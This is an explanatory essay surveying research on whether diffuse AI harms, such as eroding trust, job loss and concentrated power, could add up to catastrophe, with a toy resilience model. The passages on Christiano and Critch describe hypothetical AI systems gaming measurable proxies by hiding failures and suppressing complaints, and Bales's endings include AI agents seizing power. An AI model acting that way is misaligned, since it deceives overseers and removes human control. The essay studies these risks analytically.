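# Can diffuse AI harms lead to catastrophe, and how should they rank against specific risks?

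## What is a diffuse AI harm, and what would count as a catastrophe?

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive as an event, such as an attack or an accident. Others would build up from small changes that nobody treats as an emergency, such as falling trust in public institutions, lost jobs, growing dependence on machines, and power concentrating in fewer hands. Researchers disagree about whether these gradual harms could end in catastrophe, and about how much effort they deserve compared with the threat of an attack. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "catastrophe" and "no clear failure mode" to mean different things.

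Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, a small group wants to cause mass death, and an AI model helps them make a pathogen they could not have made alone. They release it in a city, which starts a pandemic. Investigators could later identify the people, the model, the help it gave and the date of the release.

The other case is a country that changes gradually over twenty years. Judges come to rely on machine-written drafts and look less closely at the arguments. Newspapers lose their readers to automatic summaries and close. Firms stop hiring beginners, so fewer people have jobs and can threaten to strike. Every AI system involved works roughly as its maker advertised. By the end, citizens can hardly get a fair hearing or a reliable account of what the government has done, and no single event marks when things went wrong.

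The pathogen release is a specific risk, which means someone can describe step by step how its cause leads to harm. The country's decline is a diffuse harm, which arises from many actors and small effects over time rather than from a single event or failure. A failure mode is an identifiable way a system breaks down and causes harm. The term comes from engineering, where analysts list the ways a design could fail and score each for how often it is likely to occur and how easy it would be to detect. Writers on AI use it more loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "failure-mode analysis" to mean a conceptual study, without scores, of pathways to disaster and the barriers that might stop them. A threat model is a detailed account of the mechanisms by which AI could cause a given harm. The country's decline has no failure mode in the engineering sense,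 because nothing breaks, but someone could still write a threat model for it.

### What "no clear failure mode" can mean

"No clear failure mode" may mean that no single event produces the harm, that no actor is responsible for it, or that nobody has yet described how it would come about. A harm can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, if a government uses AI surveillance to wear down its opponents over twenty years, no single event produces the harm, but the government is clearly responsible for it.

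We can infer little about how likely or grave a harm is from the lack of a single event. The standard comparison is climate change, which Kasirzadeh (2024) uses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor, but their combined effect may be irreversible, and scientists can describe the mechanism in detail. Without a single event, though, there is no alarm and no date that forces anyone to act. A slow harm also leaves a society more time to notice and correct it, but whether societies use that time is an empirical question.

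Diffuse harms are hard to remedy because no single actor is responsible for them, although some people are usually partly at fault. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that the word "structural" suggests a problem in which no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Other participants point to negligence, which lies somewhere between accident and misuse. Lawyers distinguish further grades, such as recklessness and harm that a person foresees as a side effect but doesn't aim for. In the declining country, many people are a little negligent. Regulators and courts struggle with this because stopping any one person changes almost nothing, but that is no reason to think the harm less likely.

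An undescribed pathway differs because the gap is in the evidence. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advanced AI will bring upheaval even if developers build it safely and people use it responsibly, and that it is prudent to expect unforeseen risks as a result, some possibly catastrophic. The argument has some merit, since a list of known pathways partly reflects where people have looked. But it doesn't explain how upheaval would lead to catastrophe, and no observation could count against it. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that every transition in a pathway needs its own argument and that evidence for one step does not establish the others. By that standard, an undescribed pathway supports general caution but provides little basis for estimating a probability.

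### Misuse, accident and structure

Analysts used to divide AI risks mostly into misuse and accident, and the declining country fits neither. Misuse covered people who use AI unethically, especially with malice, as when someone makes a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording) to disrupt politics. Accident covered AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's environment and incentives.

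Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the two older categories, misuse and accidents, focus only on the last link in the causal chain, which is the person who misused the tool or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that link too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. Their counterexample is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent account, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so contributed to a war that many of the participants entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could contribute to a war without being misused or malfunctioning. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made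 the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI that makes submarines and missile launchers easier to track could put that ability in doubt. Even a state with purely defensive motives would then have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve any AI system. They left open how plausible this is.

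Incentives also affect how people build AI. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Commentators had blamed the vision system, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

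One could classify that crash equally well as an accident or as a structural harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. On this view, even the pathogen case has structural causes if AI speeds up biotechnology and so puts dangerous tools within reach of more people. In the comments, a co-author went further and called the scheme mostly an unnecessary abstraction. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of these.

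Structural risk is therefore different from diffuse harm, since "structural" describes a harm's causes and "diffuse" describes how it unfolds. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but was over in seconds. The distinction matters for any ranking because work on incentives can also lower specific risks, and counting only its effect on diffuse harms underestimates its value.

### How large a harm has to be

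Authors differ enormously in what they count as a "catastrophe". The highest bar is existential catastrophe, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats this as essentially equivalent to an earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which intelligent life from Earth either dies out prematurely or permanently loses most of the good future it could have had. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord says more simply that either everyone dies, or civilisation collapses and cannot recover.

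Under this definition, the number of deaths alone does not determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. According to the New York Review of Books, Derek Parfit, Ord's teacher, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the death of the last one percent destroys the whole future. If the survivors of the 99 percent war rebuilt, the war would not be an existential catastrophe, even though it would be the worst event in history.

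*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold at the other end of the range. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. The study counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. The researchers raised the financial threshold from 10 billion dollars after a pilot test, because existing estimates already put some current damage above that figure.

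If AI-assisted fraud took 150 billion dollars from households and firms in one year, through millions of separate thefts, the harm would be diffuse and would exceed the Delphi threshold by 50 percent. Yet the loss would be less than a fifth of one percent of what the world produces in a year, and it would not affect humanity's long-term potential. A million deaths would also be a small share of humanity, about one person in eight thousand.

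Saeri and colleagues do not claim that their three thresholds are equally severe, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic change, which could distort the severity estimates. An earlier forecasting tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths, and they cite this difference as one reason its probabilities were lower. A probability of "catastrophe" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold, and sometimes even with it. For example, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" within a hundred years at about 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he does not say exactly what that term covers and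 gives no other estimate for AI, so his estimate does not show how much of the danger, if any, he considers diffuse.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's standard needlessly high because it puts planet-wide violence and mass suffering in a lesser class. This is a fair complaint against anyone who treats the lesser class as unimportant. It is a weaker objection to the definition itself, which singles out losses that no later generation can repair.

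### Does a catastrophe have to be a single event?

Ord adds a condition that seems to rule out diffuse harms regardless of the evidence. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a set of events that only together amount to something bad. He also says that a truly existential catastrophe has to be the moment that decides human history.

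Read strictly, this requires a single event to cause the catastrophe, which would exclude a worldwide version of the declining country however badly it ended. That reading is hard to defend, because the definition rests on lost potential. Imagine a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. The people living under it have lost the same future whether it took power in a coup or through twenty years of small concessions, yet the strict reading counts only the coup as an existential catastrophe. Ord's own account of climate change also counts against the strict reading. He describes it as a gradual, continuous process that sums small effects from everyone's choices, and he still considers it a threat to humanity. Kasirzadeh cites the passage and adds that the point had not been made about existential risk from AI.

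On a looser reading, a catastrophe requires only a moment after which recovery is impossible, however long it takes to reach that moment. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, in which small disruptions weaken society until a trigger brings it down, easily meets this definition. No one has to notice the moment when it happens. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this and a resistance movement still has hope. In her view, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even if humanity never learns that it was permanent.

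It is not obvious that there has to be a moment at all. Greaves also considers a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown and argues that it should still count as an existential catastrophe. But if a 1 percent chance of escape is compatible with catastrophe, permanence comes in degrees, and the chance of recovery could slide from 90 percent to 1 percent over decades without a sharp break anywhere. One of the definitions she examines fits such a slide, because it compares two times and does not require anyone to pick out an event. Write E(t) for the expected value of humanity's future given the objective chances at time t, and count immediate, painless extinction as zero. An existential catastrophe then occurs between t₁ and t₂ if

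E(t₁) − E(t₂) > α · E(t₁),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves mentions 90 percent and considers 50 percent reasonable too. If every year of decline removes 5 percent of the expected value that is left, no single year comes near either figure. After twenty years 64 percent has gone, which is a catastrophe at the 50 percent bar. The 90 percent bar takes 45 years.

Because objective chances depend on the level at which one describes the world, Greaves leans towards a different definition, on which a particular event lowers expected value. She adds that it is natural, though not obligatory, to restrict what counts as an event, so that humanity's never settling another planet would not be one. A long erosion of courts and newspapers still seems to count, since things do happen in it. Her plausible examples of the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an event that greatly raises the value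 of the future, include the industrial revolution, which took decades, and it would be odd to allow slow events only when they turn out well.

The literature has included slow catastrophes from early on. Bostrom's typology, as summarised in the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*, distinguishes "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out relatively suddenly, from "crunches", in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential to advance, for instance because it has exhausted its resources. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish permanent human disempowerment from extinction and irreversible collapse, and note that disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster. They count the loss of human influence as existential only once no realistic means of restoring it remains.

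Ord's wording does exclude a long run of wars, slumps and epidemics that people recover from one after another, however terrible the total, but a requirement of permanence would exclude that anyway. The case for diffuse existential catastrophe therefore depends much more on permanence than on the number of events. Anyone arguing that the declining country is such a catastrophe, or that a world like it would be, has to explain why the next generation could not repair the courts, newspapers and labour market, as well as show that they are getting worse.

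## How could many small harms end in collapse?

Societies regularly go through bank failures, fallen governments and epidemics, and they repair most of the damage before the next blow comes. Anyone who thinks small AI harms could add up to collapse therefore has to explain why repair would stop working. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Philosophical Studies*, traces how disruptions could spread and compound. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how some harms could leave a society less able to deal with the others.

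### From a small disruption to a threshold

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that small disruptions wear down a society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She explains how the disruptions lead to collapse using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. Researchers have also used it to study financial shocks and climate tipping points.

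The process starts with a perturbation, a disturbance that may be minor in itself, such as a bug in an AI model that other software depends on. Its effects then spread through a network, as when one mistaken trade sets off a chain of automatic responses in a financial market.

In the third stage the effects compound. When a power station fails, its neighbours take on its load. If that overloads one of them, it fails too, and the remaining stations have even more to carry. AI systems could compound errors in a similar way when one system's faulty output becomes the next system's input. The effects can also grow through a feedback loop. Kasirzadeh's political example is a government that increases surveillance, meets resistance from its citizens, and responds with more surveillance.

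The last stage is a transition at a threshold, or tipping point. The system withstands small changes until it reaches the threshold, and then one more moves the whole system into a different state. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that holds under rising pressure until it shatters.

Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that minor failures in a complex and tightly connected system can combine into a disaster even if each component seems to work as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on this theory and gives the example of a supply chain so highly optimised that a small interruption makes the whole chain fail. The paper calls such pathways non-linear, and classes an AI-assisted biological attack as linear because the misuse leads directly to the deaths.

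Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative pathway, in which many AI systems each affect only some parts of the economy, politics or the military. The danger comes from their effects combining and from a gradual loss of the ability to correct them. On the decisive pathway, by contrast, a single superintelligent system affects every part of society unchecked.

Kasirzadeh's clearest examples come from machines and markets, where effects spread quickly and by fixed rules. A power line takes on extra load whether or not anyone agrees to it. Courts, newspapers and labour markets are slower, and the people in them can see trouble coming and change how they work. The examples therefore show that the pattern exists, but not that societies follow it. She acknowledges that researchers still have to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and check them against historical data and experiments, and that it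 remains unclear which signs would warn of an approaching threshold.

### Kasirzadeh's world of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after Manipulation, Insecurity, Surveillance and the erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation, and Rights infringement.

In one hypothetical future, AI assistants help run homes, businesses and cities. Some also feed people personalized propaganda that adapts to their responses. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack national infrastructure. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes it needed. The richest 0.1 percent control more than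 70 percent of the world's wealth. Citizens who know that someone may be watching keep their objections to themselves.

In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people too divided to work together to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

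A thought experiment like this can show that a hypothesis is coherent. A reader who thought only a superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe now has a sequence of events that leads to one without a superintelligence, and can ask which step is wrong. The thought experiment can't show how likely that sequence is. Every added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. That isn't evidence against the hypothesis, because many other sequences would also fit it.

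Some details of the scenario weaken its support for the hypothesis, though. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could topple a society once it is fragile enough, but the scenario's simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To isolate the effect of the slow damage, one would have to ask whether a 2040 society without that damage would recover from the same attacks. The scenario also includes AI-made pathogens, which are a specific risk, so it mixes the two kinds of danger that a ranking has to separate.

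Kasirzadeh's story ends with a weaker claim than the hypothesis requires. She concludes that recovery would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility, which leaves open whether the collapse is irreversible. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

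Covid-19 is good evidence that shocks now travel far, but much weaker evidence that the world can't recover from them, because the connections that spread shocks also carry vaccines, money and expertise. In her own scenario, the United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and finance by 2040. That split makes cooperation harder, but it also removes some of the channels through which a failure in one bloc would reach the other.

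Near the end of the paper, Kasirzadeh remarks that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it does little to support either hypothesis. She also allows a more modest reading, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that isn't existential. This version doesn't depend on irreversibility, and MISTER supports it much better than the existential one.

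### Bales's three claims

Bales tries to explain the steps between small harms and collapse, in which one harm makes another worse. He uses the term "polycrisis" for several harms that interact and so do more damage together than they would separately. To distinguish his model from the usual takeover scenarios, he assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. AI still becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the military and research.

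The first claim, HARMS, is that AI will cause harm in several distinct ways. Bales's list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lost wages and jobs, and the concentration of wealth and power. How finely to divide these harms is partly a matter of convenience. Bales notes that we could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as two separate harms, but that this would be uninformative. Not every harm has to occur, as long as enough do. HARMS is the easiest of the claims to accept, although Bales warns that his survey of AI capabilities is a snapshot, and he finished the paper in February 2025.

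INTERACTION, the second claim, is that these harms together do much more damage than they would separately. Bales looks for a general mechanism behind this rather than arguing from particular pairs of harms, such as hackers stealing the knowledge needed to make AI-developed weapons. He proposes that some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to challenges of any kind, and he describes four ways this could happen.

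One way is through the breakdown of the social contract. Bales draws this idea from work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on inequality and unrest. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite to escape relative poverty and share in its power. Those who fail have a reason to overthrow the elite, and they can find supporters among others who feel left out. The struggle weakens the state, which then handles other problems badly. AI would contribute by raising unemployment and inequality.

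Harms can also exhaust a society. Officials, doctors and engineers who are busy with one emergency have less time for the next. During the worst of Covid-19, for example, the British health system had little spare capacity. Repeated disasters may also lead to what researchers call disaster fatigue, in which people become defeatist and stop making good use of the resources they still have.

Bales's third mechanism is that elites can pay to avoid harm. If an accident closes a public hospital, the rich can go to a private one, and if there is violence in the streets, they can live in gated communities. They notice less of the damage and have less reason to act, yet they hold much of the power needed to respond. This argument seems most convincing for the early stages. A long blackout or a market crash would hurt the rich too, so their indifference should shrink as the harms grow, although by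 then it may be harder to act.

The last mechanism is the decay of public knowledge. Disinformation leads some people to believe false things and others to distrust reliable sources, while AI changes the world so quickly that even careful people struggle to keep up. Without a shared understanding of what is happening, a society will find it hard to agree on how to respond.

These effects can also feed back on themselves. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation makes society function less well, which raises unemployment. Unemployment leaves more people alienated, and alienated people are easier to misinform. Bales says such loops are most worrying when the extra harm shrinks slowly, or not at all, from one round to the next. For example, if each round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total comes to twice the original harm. If each round adds 90 percent as much, the total is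 ten times the original, and if the rounds don't shrink at all, the total grows without limit.

The third claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm would cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three possible endings:

- Extreme concentration of power, in which a few states, companies or people use AI to gain control and keep it.
- Systemic loss of control, in which competition pushes people to hand one decision after another to AI systems, until nobody is in a position to steer.
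- AI takeover, in which AI agents seize power from a society too weak and divided to stop them.

Bales admits that this part is speculative, and it's the weakest part of the argument. The first two endings destroy humanity's potential only if they last. He says that elites might use their power to keep it for a long time, and that groups that gave up AI would lose out to those that kept it. These are reasons to expect a bad situation to persist, but they don't show that it would be permanent.

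None of the endings is a collapse in Kasirzadeh's sense, either. Two of them could leave a working economy and a strong state. Kulveit and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose their influence without society breaking down. Bales recognizes that his first ending needs capable states while INTERACTION needs weak ones. He suggests that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and become a strong dictatorship. In a note, he mentions routes closer to collapse, such as a pandemic or nuclear war that a weakened society handles badly, or new weapons designed by AI.

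Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve more study. He compares his work to NASA's search for ways a space mission might fail, which doesn't require proof that any of the failures will happen. He acknowledges that AI might also help defenders of computer networks more than attackers, catch disinformation, or make governments more effective. Some harms might even reduce others, as when a dramatic accident persuades a government to regulate. He sets these possibilities aside because he wants to describe the worst scenarios and expects the harmful effects to dominate in them.

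That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it means we can't use the model to estimate how likely a polycrisis is, because the likelihood depends on what Bales leaves out. He accepts this and says he hasn't established that the risk calls for countermeasures.

### When harm damages recovery

A toy model, made for this text and fitted to no data, shows how much depends on INTERACTION. Let R stand for a society's resilience, on a scale from 0 (it can't recover from anything) to 1 (full strength). In each period, AI harms subtract an amount h, and the society repairs part of the damage. Suppose first that it always makes good a fifth of what is missing:

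new R = R + 0.2(1 − R) − h

Resilience settles where repair equals harm. With h = 0.04, that happens at R = 0.8. If harm rises by half, to 0.06, resilience settles at 0.7. The society is worse off but stable, and it recovers if harm falls again.

Now suppose that repair takes working institutions, so that a weaker society also repairs more slowly:

new R = R + 0.2R(1 − R) − h

With h = 0.04, resilience settles near 0.72, which isn't very different from before. With h = 0.06, it never settles and falls to zero, because repair in this version peaks at 0.05 per period, when R = 0.5. Any steady harm above 0.05 therefore exceeds repair at every level of R.

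| Harm per period | Resting level, steady repair | Resting level, repair depends on R | Point below which R falls to zero (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.048 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.06 | 0.70 | none | any level |

The table also shows precisely what interaction means. In the first version, a single harm of 0.03 reduces the society's resilience by 0.15, and two such harms reduce it by 0.30, which is exactly the sum. In the second version, either harm alone reduces resilience by about 0.18, but the two together eliminate it.

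The last column shows how large Kasirzadeh's trigger has to be. When harm is 0.04, a sudden shock has to remove about 0.45 of resilience to push the society past the point of no return. When harm is 0.048, a shock of 0.20 is enough. The resting level falls only from 0.72 to 0.60 between those two cases, so the society looks somewhat worse, but its margin of safety shrinks by more than half. The version with steady repair has no point of no return, so the society recovers from a single shock of any size.

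The fall to zero can also look gradual until near the end. If harm rises from 0.04 to 0.06 and stays there, resilience takes 44 periods to run out. It drops by only 0.10 between the tenth period and the twentieth, but by 0.30 in the last ten. Returning harm to 0.04 within roughly the first 35 periods would let resilience recover to 0.72. After that, harm would have to be cut below 0.04 to prevent collapse.

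The dispute is therefore about whether harm damages society's capacity to recover, and by how much. Someone could accept every item on Bales's list and still expect society to do no worse than settle at a lower level. Bales's four mechanisms are the most valuable part of his paper because they give reasons to think that repair depends on resilience, whereas Kasirzadeh mostly asserts that self-correction weakens. But Bales doesn't measure the effect, and no one has ruled out that real societies resemble the first version most of the time and the second only when they're close to ruin.

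AI's benefits could prevent a collapse by speeding up repair. If they raised the repair rate in the second version from 0.2 to 0.25, the society facing a harm of 0.06 would settle at 0.6. Outside aid worth 0.02 per period would also prevent collapse, by reducing the net harm from 0.06 to 0.04. The world as a whole can't receive such aid, but a single country can, so a global collapse would require harm to weaken most regions at about the same time.

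### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out society's response. In his view, their feedback loops only make matters worse, and the people in these scenarios don't seriously resist the decline. He thinks this is implausible because disruptive technologies have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development, tried to corrupt training data, and held strikes over the use of AI in creative work.

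Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, a public that expects AI to take over may force governments to restrict it long before that happens. He calls a sudden social change caused by the expected arrival of advanced AI a "social singularity". Countries would also respond differently, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He therefore expects history to branch many times, whereas Kasirzadeh describes a single gradual decline.

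The charge against Kasirzadeh is somewhat overstated. Her diagram of the accumulative pathway includes temporary recoveries, and she discusses the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. But Jedlička is right that she hardly describes what the correction would be or who would carry it out. In her MISTER scenario, automation removes nearly 40 percent of jobs, and the only obstacles to compensation she mentions are political constraints and corporate resistance. She doesn't consider how the people who lost their jobs would vote at the next election. The objection applies less to Bales, because he acknowledges that harms can provoke useful reactions and claims only plausibility.

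In the toy model, public pressure can prevent collapse if it comes early enough. Suppose harm is 0.06 per period and public pressure can cut it to 0.045. If the public reacts when resilience has fallen to 0.6, the decline stops and resilience stays close to that level. If the public reacts only at 0.3, the same cut doesn't stop the decline, because a society that weak repairs just 0.042 per period.

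A reaction may also be ineffective. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no good historical example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. It has mostly caused delays. They do mention New Jersey, where a law inspired by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, and that a country that bans AI may fall behind those that don't.

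A deeper problem with the objection from conflict is that conflict could also contribute to collapse. Jedlička treats popular anger as a force that could correct the course of AI, while in Bales's account anger over inequality breaks the social contract and weakens the state. The same strike or uprising could reduce the harm if it leads to new rules on how firms use AI, or reduce resilience if it leads to years of political violence. Jedlička himself expects that some conflicts could turn violent, and he warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves in future because they have often done so before. His argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt a smooth slide into collapse than one that involves conflict.

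### Why the alarm may come late

People need a warning to react in time, and Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains why slow risks may not provide one. *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* takes up Kasirzadeh's distinction and uses financial crises as the model case of an accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept absorbing shocks, and nothing happened that would have led to stricter rules before reserves fell past a tipping point.

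Cappelen and colleagues had hoped that a serious AI accident might rally support for a ban. Vredenburgh finds this convincing for decisive risks but less so for accumulative ones, because a system that withstands every shock until it reaches a tipping point may produce no accident beforehand that could have that effect.

She doubts that the precautionary principle would work better. Roughly, this is the principle that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. A government that considers one new AI system at a time will find that each adds very little risk and brings real benefits, so it will approve them all. If it considered them all together, the same principle might forbid them. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess the systems one at a time or together. In the toy model, if each new system adds 0.001 to a harm that starts at 0.04,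 the first lowers the resting level by about 0.01. The eleventh adds the same amount of harm but takes the total past 0.05, beyond which there is no resting level.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that politics works this way but deny that this is a flaw in the principle. They argue that a government applying it properly would take into account how this year's AI makes next year's harder to give up, and that at some point the growing risk would cross the line, even if nobody could say exactly when. They seem right about an ideal government, but Vredenburgh is worried about actual governments, which would have to recognise that moment while each decision in front of them still looked harmless.

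They also point out that how fast a process unfolds doesn't determine how it ends. AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then kill everyone at once, while a sudden nuclear war might leave survivors in lasting poverty. They are sceptical about one slow outcome, in which people live on indefinitely in misery. They ask why AI systems that were in control and competing with people for resources would leave people at subsistence rather than drive them extinct. Bales's second ending suggests an answer. Competing systems that each pursue a narrow target, such as profit or economic output, could leave most people badly off as a side effect, even if no system wanted either result.

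Kasirzadeh's governance proposals follow from this problem of late warning. For decisive risks, she recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for its development and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for danger across the whole banking system. She wants both, and she wants safety researchers to pay as much attention to compounding social harms as to the failures of a superintelligence. She argues that separate frameworks now cover ethical, catastrophic and existential risks, so a danger that builds up between them may go unnoticed.

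Vredenburgh considers the objection that so many interacting effects are impossible to track. She replies that a complicated model is more realistic than a simple one and shows us where to monitor. It can only do that once someone has decided what to measure. After the financial crisis, central banks adopted stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would still meet its capital and cash requirements after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI, but says that researchers still have to develop them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a position paper from October 2026, addresses harms on a much smaller scale, which build up over a person's repeated use of AI. But it insists on asking whether a course of events makes some specified bad outcome more likely, which would help here.

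In the toy model, society recovers more slowly from small setbacks as harm approaches the threshold for collapse. When harm is 0.04, it recovers from half of a small setback in about seven periods. At 0.048 it needs about seventeen, although its resting level is still 0.6. If real societies behave like this, their recovery times would lengthen well before they reached the threshold. Researchers could track how long courts take to clear a backlog after a disruption, or how long hospitals take to return to normal after a cyberattack. A budget cut could also cause longer delays, so they would not prove that collapse was near, but steady recovery times across many sectors would be evidence against the accumulative story.

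## How could people lose control of society without a collapse?

People could lose control of a society that still recovers quickly from every shock. Its courts might clear a backlog in days because machines decide the cases, and its hospitals might run better than ever. Those who worry about this outcome expect people to lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any breakdown, because all three will be able to run without them.

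### Whimpers and production webs

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an early account of how this could happen, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because it requires understanding why some actions turn out well. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies, so it improves persuasion much more than understanding.

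People then come to rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Suppose a city judges its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. AI that optimises those numbers may begin with better patrols, but eventually it improves them more by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Officials can fix the measures for a while. Once the system is too complex for them to follow, they need machines to fix it, and those machines are also optimised for something measurable. Christiano, who calls this outcome "going out with a whimper", expects people to grow richer for some time while it happens, so well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

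Christiano describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The loss of control he calls a "whimper" therefore results from a technical failure, even though no machine visibly malfunctions.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts more of the blame on competition. In his story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and utilities, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Courts struggle to find a harm because the test in competition law is whether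 consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on them too much to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which arrives no matter who is in front. If he is right, making one company or AI system safe would change little, because another would take its place.

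Critch's retellings show less than they seem to, because they vary who automates first, but in every version governments fall behind and the companies keep expanding production after it has stopped benefiting their owners. Software that served the shareholders would presumably stop before it used up the oxygen they breathe. Critch says that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the early days to produce good business results, so his story seems to need a technical failure as well. One could reply that each company might serve its owners well, given what the others are doing, while all of them together produce something no owner wants, as fishing fleets can when they empty a sea. Anyone making this reply would have to explain why owners, voters and governments wouldn't agree on limits, as they sometimes have for fishing.

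### Why institutions have served people

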